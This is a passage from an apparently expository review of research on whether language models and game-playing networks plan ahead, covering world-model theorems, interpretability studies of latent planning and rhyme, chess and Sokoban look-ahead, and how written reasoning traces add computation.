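It isn't clear how much of the partial success came from written reasoning. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning generally worsened its performance. Removing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning sometimes improved its performance a lot, perhaps because it then relied on its hidden states instead of a faulty written account. All four models date from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what models in late 2026 can do.

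### What a capable agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof about what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned, rather than tests of particular networks. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out from its choices how its environment changes.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. It also assumes that the agent always sees the current state and that it is possible to get from any state to any other. The probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, written *P*ₛₛ′(*a*), depends on nothing else and never changes. These probabilities are the transition model for a world that involves chance.

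The agent chooses its actions deterministically, based on its goal and what has happened so far. A goal can have several parts in a fixed order, such as "clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger", and it can include alternatives. Let *n* be the largest number of parts the agent can handle. For every goal with up to *n* parts, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ limits how far the agent can fall short.

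If all this holds, an observer who gives the agent goals and watches what it does can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, if a transition has a probability of 0.5 and an agent has δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.24 of the true probability when the agent can handle goals with 11 parts, and within 0.075 when it can handle goals with 101 parts. Researchers can therefore recover an accurate model even from an unreliable agent, provided it can handle long enough goals.

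In the proof, an observer offers the agent a choice of bets. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens with a probability of 0.7, and the observer wants to discover this number. The observer tells the robot to push the door ten times and to aim for one of two results, either that the door opens at most *r* times or that it opens more than *r* times. The robot should choose "more than" if *r* is 2 and "at most" if *r* is 9. The observer can tell from the robot's actions which result it is pursuing.

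As the observer raises *r*, a perfect robot switches at 7, the median number of openings. It would switch there only if the door's probability were between about 0.64 and 0.74. With more pushes, this range shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. The observer can repeat the procedure for every state, action and result to learn the whole transition model.

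The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals all concern the next step, because they can choose well without knowing the exact probabilities. To open a door on its next step, a robot only has to know that pushing works more often than pulling. It would make the same choice whether pushing worked 20% of the time or 90%, as long as pulling worked less often. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer may be unable to infer anything useful about the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, even if that behaviour is perfect.

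They also tried the procedure on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about δ. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem is consistent with the behaviour of the Manhattan network trained on shortest routes, which nearly always reached its destination yet had no coherent map. Reaching a destination counts as a goal with one part, however many turns it takes, and the theorem gives no useful bound when *n* is 1. The theorem would apply only if the network followed instructions with several parts, including alternatives and specific turns at specific corners.

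The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition model, but this doesn't settle whether capable agents have foresight. Richens and colleagues state that the result doesn't mean the agent uses such a model to plan. A table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem and still be a cached policy. Such a table would be impossibly large for any interesting environment, so an agent that handles many new goals probably has something more compact, but that inference isn't part of the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, whereas a language model usually has only a partial description of it.

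### Knowledge of tasks and human shortcuts

Language models may be very good at tasks while having only fragments of a world model. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) call this competence at tasks "instrumental knowledge". A model has it if it can recognise which task a text calls for and carry it out, such as writing a summary when "TL;DR" follows a long passage. They contrast this with "worldly knowledge", which draws on a structured model of objects, places and people.

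They illustrate the difference by asking GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. GPT-4 gave the right answer ten times out of ten. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", eight of the ten answers said it was easier to balance the cube on the sphere. The physics hadn't changed, so the answer must have depended on the wording. A robot that relied on such answers to choose how to stack things could reject the right option because of a synonym.

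Yildirim and Paul think language models could acquire world models, because one way to compress the training text is to recover the processes that produced it. They take the Othello results as a sign that this can happen, but have three reservations. The network needed over a million games to learn one small board. Every square had its own token, whereas ordinary text doesn't divide the world up so neatly. And a full world model may take a lot of computation to run. They therefore expect language models to recover the world only in part. Even for colours, which have a simple structure and come up constantly in text, one study found a correlation of only about 0.2 between the distances separating colours in language models and those in human perception.

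This contrast assumes that people use structured world models for everyday questions. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible completions. People chose the right one 71% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In one scenario, a cup of coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly said colder. When the scenario had a stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% said colder.

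In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong were much more likely than others to get it wrong later, so these errors weren't just lapses of attention. The models tended to make mistakes where people did. Gemma 4 12B matched people best. Its scores across types of question correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy, although it got only 61% right overall. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 did better than people, at 90% and 87%, but resembled them less.

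Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the parts of Gemma 4 12B that made its answers resemble people's. Some of its attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, responded mostly to content, such as whether a painting or a mountain was to the north. Others responded mostly to the relation, such as north or south. Switching off the content heads reduced the match with human answers far more than switching off the relation heads did. It also reduced the model's accuracy more, so some of the weaker match may reflect general damage to the model.

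Some of the human "errors" may also come from a richer model of the situation than the question required. If a stew is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, a reader could reasonably guess that Ali is about to heat the stew. The answer "warmer" is then a prediction about what Ali will do, and hardly evidence against having a world model.

Even so, the comparison weakens one argument against foresight in language models. People can look ahead, yet they still give different answers to problems with the same structure, so a model's sensitivity to wording or low compression score can't rule out foresight. The similarity doesn't show that the models have foresight either, since two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. Studdiford and Lupyan also point out that people can step back and notice an error of this kind.

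An incomplete world model can be good enough for foresight if it is accurate about the options under consideration. A driver who takes a wrong turn needs to know the nearby streets to get back on course, but the rest of their mental map can be wrong. The network trained on shortest routes lacks even this limited accuracy.

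## Looking ahead inside the network, before anything is written

A language model might represent its options accurately and still not use that representation before acting. Any test of a token before it is written has to happen in the hidden states, so researchers have searched these for signs of text that the model hasn't written yet.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's hidden states can be used to predict later events in a story. Four models wrote 500 stories each, and a fifth picked out 23,355 events and labelled whether each one changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Linear probes on the hidden state at the end of an event predicted the types of at least the next four events better than guessing from overall frequencies. But a reader could also make good guesses about later events from the story so far. Compared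 with predictors trained on the text alone, the probes were clearly better only for the very next event.

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked two small models for lists of 60 random guesses at people's heights, then tried to predict later guesses from earlier hidden states. Predictions far ahead were poor, but predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the list grew, until the hidden states accounted for about 80% of the variation in one model and nearly all of it in the other. Yan and colleagues think that plans become more stable as the model's own text fills the context. The lists may also have become more repetitive, and so easier to predict, because the models always wrote their most probable token.

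*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, although the model has nothing to plan.

### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen propose a stricter test. A model engages in latent planning if it has an unwritten representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

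1. **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to write that word, at least two tokens further on.
2. **Backward planning.** It also causes the model to write a lead-up that makes the word fit.

For example, a model may already represent "Austin" after "The capital of Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was.

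Their main example is "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and the model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. To find out how it chooses, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of each layer's computation as many separate features, with only a few active at once. They then traced how the features affected each other and the output. In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". These fed into other features that made "an" more probable.

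They tested five Qwen-3 models. All of them wrote "a" in over 80% of the cases that called for it, but "a" is the more common word. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters wrote "a" every time. The 4B and 8B models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14B model got more than 80% of them right.

In another task, the text was "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and the next word should be "is" because the answer is 1. Models smaller than 14B could often do the subtraction but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog", so the number they could work out didn't affect the verb before it. Results were weaker on a Spanish task that required choosing "el" or "la" before a noun.

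Hanna and Ameisen then switched off the features for the planned word, which made a correct "an" less probable. When a model had failed to write "an", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more probable, even in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting random features did not help. Cases that called for "a" hardly changed, presumably because the models write "a" by default.

The "accountant" features might have favoured "an" only because their direction in the hidden state happened to resemble the one for "an". To check this, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, leaving only this direct effect. The effect became much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through intermediate features concerned with the choice of article. The model might still be treating "an accountant" as a single long word, but they argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left". A word that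 the model hasn't written does therefore influence the one it is about to write, although the planning here reaches only a word or so ahead.

### Planned rhymes

Rhyming requires looking further ahead, because a poet who chooses the last word first can build the line around it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". As Hanna and Ameisen describe the result, the model had a "rabbit" feature that controlled the rhyme. Changing the representation of the planned word changed both the last word and the words leading up to it, which meets both conditions over most of a line.

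Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of planning in Qwen-3, using the first lines of 985 couplets. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, but it usually seemed to start the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect line endings made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

The researchers then weakened the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models ended their second line on the new sound about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of this new line and checked whether the remaining words made the new rhyme easier to reach than the original wording did. The remaining words made no difference. Without the intervention, the models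 completed the new wording with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

The models also showed signs of planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before the model wrote a phrase like "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen added such features while the models were continuing simple stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that suited the word.

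Next-token training may explain why planning is rare, since the network never has to continue from its own mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own output, may put more pressure on it to plan.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined the line break in a couplet, the last point before the second line begins. They used Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from the hidden state at the line break than from the hidden state one token later.

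They then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at layer 33 switched the second line to the other rhyme in 63% of samples. It had almost no effect in the other models, although the probes had found the rhyme information there. Replacing the hidden state at the last word of the first line did work in those models, so they apparently look up the rhyme when they need it instead of carrying a plan forward. In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from that word to the line break at around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads.

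The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui also measured which rhyme the line ended on, so their result is relevant to forward planning but doesn't show that the upcoming rhyme influenced the earlier words.

### One plan or several

Even a planned rhyme that meets both conditions is only a goal. Once "rabbit" is active, the model can choose words that lead to it. Popperian foresight would also require the network to represent another possible ending, estimate how each line would turn out, and choose by comparing them. Finding two active rhymes would not show this, because the network might settle on the one more strongly associated with "grab it" before working out anything about the resulting line. A better test would use a first line whose most obvious rhyme leads to a bad second line, and check whether the network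 drops that rhyme for this reason before writing the second line's first word.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University looked for signs that a model represents more than one continuation, which they call "branch awareness". They trained small language models to write a path from node 1 to node 2 in a network of numbered nodes, given a list of the connections in random order. Each problem had two correct answers, for example "1 11 8 2" and "1 17 13 2", and one incorrect decoy path. The three paths shared no intermediate nodes.

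The question was whether a model that wrote one correct path also had information about the other. The researchers trained an auxiliary network to compress all the hidden states from the prompt into a single code from a fixed list, and another to do the same for whole paths. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(*a*, *b*) log [ p(*a*, *b*) / (p(*a*) p(*b*)) ]

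Mutual information measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose codes A and B each have two equally common values. If the value of A determines the value of B, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the codes are independent, it is zero.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied models trained to predict the next token and models trained to predict several tokens at once. For problems that the models solved, they divided the information about the unchosen correct path by the information about the decoy.

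| Training | Nodes in path | Unchosen path ÷ decoy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 4 | 7.60 | 92% |
| Several tokens | 4 | 6.29 | 88% |
| Next token | 6 | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6 | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the hidden states contained more information about the unchosen correct path than about the decoy. The exact sizes of the ratios are less meaningful, because a ratio can be large just because the information about the decoy is close to zero, and the result also depends on how the auxiliary networks compress the hidden states.

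On the short paths, the models' hidden states from the prompt also carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, as if the models worked backwards from the goal. In a task based on artificial grammar, where local rules matter most, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens.

The study doesn't test whether the model evaluates paths, because both correct paths have the same length and count as equally good. The model might mark every node that lies on a route between the start and the goal, without treating the routes as alternatives. The hidden states hold little information about the decoy, which could mean that the model considered it and ruled it out, or that it never represented it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also didn't alter any hidden states, so it is unclear whether the information about the second path affected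 what the model wrote.

### Chess and Sokoban

The evidence for looking ahead is stronger for some networks that play games. Nobody could tell from the moves of Ruoss and colleagues' chess network whether it looked ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked inside a similar network, the one that suggests moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They used it without the engine's search program, so it chose each move in a single forward pass through 15 layers. The network has a separate hidden state for each square of the board, as a language model has one for each token.

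The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the first move should depend on information stored at h4, where the rook lands on the third move.

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position that altered the best move. They then copied the hidden state of one square at a time from the changed position into the original. Doing this in layer 10 for the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The most influential other square reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, excluding the first move's landing square and the square they changed.

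They also found an attention head that often carries information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. Setting this single attention weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks, and seem to help work out what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet. One would expect a transition model to do this kind of computation. A probe could read the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

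These results concern the line of play that the network goes on to choose, and Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that it does consider more than one, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot with the position. Even when the network looks ahead, the result may not decide its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override Leela's look-ahead. In such positions, the network would fail the control condition.

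Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and it helps to reject such pushes in advance. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without an explicit simulator. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

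Bush and colleagues define planning in a way that is close to the four conditions. Linear probes could read from the hidden states which way the network was going to push a box off each square. In one example, the network first planned a direct route that was impassable, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers could steer what the network did by changing the plans in its hidden states.

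Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. For each square and direction, certain numbers in the hidden state are high if a box is going to move that way from that square. The network's weights extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights must therefore encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a transition model. Obstacles contribute negative values, which spread back along a path and erase the steps that led to the dead end. If two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

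When the researchers repeatedly erased the stored values of 59 path components, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path components lowered it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other components. By changing the planned path of a box, the researchers made the network take a different action of their choosing in 86% of cases.

This network comes close to meeting all four conditions. It represents possible paths, extends them according to the rules of the game, eliminates blocked ones and acts on what remains. Its evaluation is fairly crude, since a path mainly has to be passable and stronger than its rivals. The network also seems to benefit from more time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that such a network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra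 rounds of computation before it pushes a box.

Training by trial and error can therefore produce a system that avoids some errors without having to make them first. Language models may not contain the same mechanism. The Sokoban network reuses its layers many times, its hidden states have the same grid layout as the game, and it was penalized for its own bad moves during training. A language model runs through its layers once per token and is trained mostly on text written by people.

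### Silent intermediate steps

To predict a consequence inside one forward pass, a language model has to compute an intermediate result and use it in a later layer without writing it down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, gives the most detailed evidence so far that models do this. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words a hidden state is disposed to make the model say, now or later.

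The method starts by measuring how a small change to a hidden state *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* would change the final-layer hidden states at that position and every later position *t*′. It averages these effects over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

To read a hidden state, the researchers multiply it by *J*ℓ and turn the result into a score for each token, as the model does after its last layer. The averaging removes effects specific to a single prompt and leaves a general tendency to say a word if a suitable context arises.

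One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

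The "spider" direction might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer, 8. If so, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect at the same depth. But swapping the intermediate step, here the animal, took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth. In another example, Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21 first, 42 some layers later and 49 near the end, so a single forward pass can contain several steps, each depending on the one before.

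The lens also showed Sonnet 4.5 planning a rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" already appeared in the lens at the start of that line. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The model changed "coming" to "morning" to suit the new rhyme, which is backward planning over a short distance, though this is a single example.

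In one experiment, the prompt contained a history of choices between A and B, a statement that the latest outcome had made the model happy or sad, and an instruction to consider repeating or switching its choice. The lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case. Exchanging these representations reversed the choice, so the unwritten strategy controlled the action. However, the model was reacting to an outcome already given in the prompt. Repeating what worked and switching after a failure is a Skinnerian rule, which the model could follow without predicting the result of either choice.

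Gurnee and colleagues also tested what happens without these representations. At each position, they removed the ten word directions that were most active in a range of layers, sparing words that the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding answers in a passage. It got much worse at questions that needed an intermediate step, and the heaviest intervention reduced its accuracy on these to almost zero. Its scores on analogies, translation, summaries and sonnets fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. The intervention harmed its performance on maths problems far less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

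A representation of this kind can be present without affecting a particular task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, the lens showed the word "Spanish". Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in. When asked for a famous author in that language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So finding a bad consequence with the lens would not be enough to show that the model takes it into account.

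Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the global workspace, which is part of a theory of how a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for reasoning, speech and deliberate action. Anthropic invited two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), written with colleagues, they call the finding a landmark but have several reservations.

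In the brain, a stimulus enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache think this has yet to be fully demonstrated in the model, though new experiments during their exchange with Anthropic showed later layers settling abruptly on one reading of an ambiguous word. Dehaene and Naccache were also struck that the model's workspace seemed to hold about 25 concepts, when human working memory holds three or four items. Further analysis suggested that many of these concepts belonged together and that the workspace held about six separate ideas. The most important difference for foresight is that activity in the brain can circulate and sustain itself, whereas a forward pass goes through the layers once. Dehaene and Naccache note that successive layers and the text the model writes may partly make up for this.

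Neel Nanda, who leads a research team on language models at Google DeepMind, replicated the core results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. In the same collection, he accepts that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory, but describes the lens as an imperfect way of reading it and expects many false positives. The basic version of the lens can detect only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could easily miss a candidate such as "take the road around".

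Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study AI consciousness, suggest in their commentary that models might use this workspace to weigh options against their goals. The workspace seems to have room for several candidates, and in the arithmetic, one step can feed into another. But Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on silent reasoning follow a single chain of steps to an answer. They don't show a model predicting the results of two actions and rejecting the worse one.

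### Training networks to look ahead

If ordinary training does little to encourage looking ahead, developers can change it. Training networks to predict several tokens at once has had modest effects on both the path-finding models and Zhong and colleagues' routes through Manhattan. In work at Apple, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026, *Thinking into the Future*) tried latent lookahead, which gives the network extra steps of computation before it selects a token.

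At chosen points, the network feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, without first turning it into a token. Repeating this several times produces a short series of hidden states. The first is trained to predict the next token, the second the token after that, and so on. Each can draw on all the others, so a prediction about a later token can change the prediction for the next one. The network then writes only the next token.

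Noci and colleagues use a Sudoku puzzle to explain the purpose of looking ahead. The first empty cell could hold a 1 or a 3, and a program that fills in the cells in order has to choose immediately. But a later cell in the same row can only hold a 3, so the first must be a 1. By looking ahead, the program can rule out the 3 before it fills in the first cell.

| Training | 4 × 4 Sudoku | 9 × 9 Sudoku | ProsQA (logic questions) | Mazes |
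|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 78.0% | 12.5% | 80.5% | 18.5% |
| With added pause tokens | 86.0% | 12.5% | 82.5% | 19.5% |
| Latent lookahead | 93.5% | 35.5% | 91.8% | 21.5% |

The pause tokens give a network extra computation without teaching it to predict further ahead. They made no difference on the full-size Sudoku, so the gain there must come from more than extra computation. The improvement on mazes was small.

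Noci and colleagues interpret the extra hidden states as combinations of several possible states, which could serve as candidates. But training always compares these hidden states with the correct solution, so the network isn't directly trained to predict what would follow from a wrong digit. It would need to make that prediction to reject the digit because of its consequences.

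## Written reasoning as trial and rejection of candidates

A reasoning model can write a wrong Sudoku digit in its trace, follow the consequences until two cells clash, and replace the digit before it answers. Latent lookahead doesn't directly train a network to do this. If we count the final answer, rather than each token, as the action being tested, this kind of revision may be the closest language models come to Popperian foresight.

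### A trace with one rejected plan

Suppose a user asks a model in what order to run three jobs on a server: a backup, an update and the deletion of old logs. The disk has 50 GB free. The backup takes up 40 GB and must come first, because it has to include the logs and the old version of the software. The update takes up 20 GB, and deleting the logs frees 30 GB. The trace for this invented example might look like this:

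| Line of the trace | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| "Backup first. Then either update and delete, or delete and update." | Candidates: two plans, neither carried out |
| "Try updating second. After the backup there are 50 − 40 = 10 GB left." | Prediction: the state after the first job |
| "The update needs 20 GB, so the disk would run out of space." | Prediction: a contradiction between the plan and the disk |
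| "That order fails." | Evaluation |
| "Delete the logs second instead." | Control: the model drops the first plan |
| "Then there are 10 + 30 = 40 GB free, and the update leaves 20." | Prediction for the second plan |
| "That works." | Evaluation |
| Answer: backup, delete, update | Control: the choice follows the evaluation |

The model rejects the bad plan before it fills a disk or reaches the user. The model does all the work in one text, without an external program such as Tree of Thoughts to organise the search.

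The text alone can't establish the control condition, because the model might have given the same answer without the trace. A researcher could test this by changing "10 GB" to "30 GB" in the second line and letting the model continue. If the answer depends on the trace, the model should now accept the first plan, since the update would fit. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) proposes comparing the effects of different traces, including a correct one, a slightly corrupted one and an irrelevant one of the same length, but reports no results. Some traces contain invalid or decorative steps, so a trace that looks like a test is only initial evidence.

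### How rewarding answers produces checking

The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with an account of its training. The developers trained one version, R1-Zero, from an ordinary base model without giving it examples of long reasoning. A program rewarded the model for correct final answers and for using the right format. During training, its written reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly went back over its steps and tried other approaches.

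This can happen without any reward for checking itself. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters in a similar way, using GRPO with groups of 16 answers and rewarding only the format and the final answer. In a hypothetical group, four answers include a check and three of them are right, while only three of the other twelve are right. Ignoring the format reward, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The average advantage is 0.77 for answers with a check and −0.26 for those without, so the algorithm makes checking more common. One habit this Skinnerian training strengthens is therefore testing an answer before giving it.

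By the same logic, training should discourage checks that don't improve accuracy. Xu and colleagues' model averaged about 1,300 characters per trace, compared with 10,600 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. When asked whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times, Qwen3-32B tended to count, express doubt about the result and count again, and was right 80.9% of the time. The smaller model typically counted once and was right 98.3% of the time. However, its training included this task, and the training limit of 4,096 tokens per answer may have helped keep its traces short.

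It is less clear whether such training gives a model new abilities or brings out ones it already had. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts by pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts is right. With the same total number of tokens, they did about equally well on an established set of maths problems, though the reasoning models were ahead on newer ones. But pass@k doesn't measure whether a model can pick out the right attempt. An ordinary model that writes fifty answers, one of them correct, gets credit for the problem without testing any of them. So even where the scores are equal, the reasoning model may have learned to recognise and drop its own bad attempts.

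Newer systems also vary how much they reason. Xu and colleagues cite GPT-5 and Claude Code, which send requests to models of different sizes or adjust the amount of reasoning to the request. Researchers know less about the reasoning traces of such commercial models because companies often show only a summary. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) left commercial models out of its main comparison for this reason. Most of the evidence on traces comes from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

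### Why written steps add computation

Parity, the question of whether a count is odd or even, shows what a model gains by writing. Suppose the model has to say whether the digit 2 occurs an odd or even number of times in a string of 100 digits. An obvious method is to go through the string and keep a running result:

parity after digit *i* = parity after digit *i* − 1, flipped if digit *i* is a 2

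Each step needs at least one more layer, as with updating an Othello board move by move. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so within one forward pass this method would run out of layers before it reached the end of the string. But if the model writes "count = 7", the next forward pass can read that result in its first layer and has all 64 layers available again. Each pass only needs to find the latest count, read the next digit and write the new count.

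*Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes "iteration heads", which are attention heads that attend to the model's own recent output and carry the interim result forward, for example from "Step 4" to "Step 5".

David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a fixed-depth transformer in 2022 that solves parity without written steps, so Pan and colleagues overstate the limit when they also list parity among the problems that such a transformer cannot solve. Attention can combine information from all positions at once, so the network doesn't have to go digit by digit. Training rarely finds such a solution, probably because changing one digit can flip the answer, however long the string is. Boman warns against general claims about what transformers can compute, because the theorems depend on assumptions about numerical precision, depth and the number of written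 tokens.

The results from Xu and colleagues show how much writing helps in practice.

| Task | Guessing | Qwen3-32B, answering directly | Qwen3-32B, with a trace | 7B model trained on the tasks, with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 46.8% | 80.9% | 98.3% |
| Cycle | 50% | 45.4% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| Subsum | 10% | 8.4% | 94.7% | 87.6% |
| School maths | 20% | 49.0% | 97.9% | 94.4% |
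| Common sense | 20% | 77.6% | 82.3% | 78.4% |

In Cycle, the model gets a jumbled list of arrows between points and has to say whether a path leads from one point to another. In Subsum, it has to give the last digit of the largest sum it can make from a list of numbers without using any two that are next to each other. Without a written trace, the model did no better than guessing on these tasks. A trace made much less difference on common-sense questions, where the model mostly needs to recall something. This fits a review of 20 benchmarks, discussed by Pan and colleagues, in which written steps helped mainly with maths and symbolic logic.

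### How far ahead the hidden states reach

The trace might still be a report of an answer the model had already found. Several earlier studies had predicted final answers from hidden states at the start of a trace. To see how generally such prediction worked, Xu and colleagues probed two models on 12 tasks: the three artificial ones in the table, three sets of maths problems, two of logic problems and four tests of knowledge or reading.

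Their probe turns a hidden state *h* into probabilities for tokens:

p = softmax(GELU(*hA*) *BL*)

The matrix *A* compresses the hidden state into 256 numbers, GELU is a simple non-linear function, and *B* expands the result. *L* is the model's own final step, which converts vectors to token scores and stays fixed while *A* and *B* are trained. One set of probes predicted the final answer, another predicted each of the next eight tokens, and a third, with a different last step, predicted the length of the whole trace.

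On the parity task, Xu and colleagues measured the probability of the final answer just after the model counted each of the last digits.

| Point in the trace | 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After the second-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Best point after the count | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The jump is striking because the whole string is in the prompt from the start. A model with the right count up to the second-last digit needs only one more digit to get the answer, but the probe found no sign that either model did this in advance. In the published examples, the digit to be counted makes up about half of the string, so the running count alone is almost no help in predicting the final parity. On Cycle, the answer similarly became readable only after the model had written out the full path or gone all the way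 round a loop.

On common-sense and knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer within the first few tokens. On almost all tasks, though, this early prediction was less accurate than the model's direct answer, and the gap was wider when compared with its answer after reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore treat the early prediction as a vague impression of the answer rather than the result of a silent plan.

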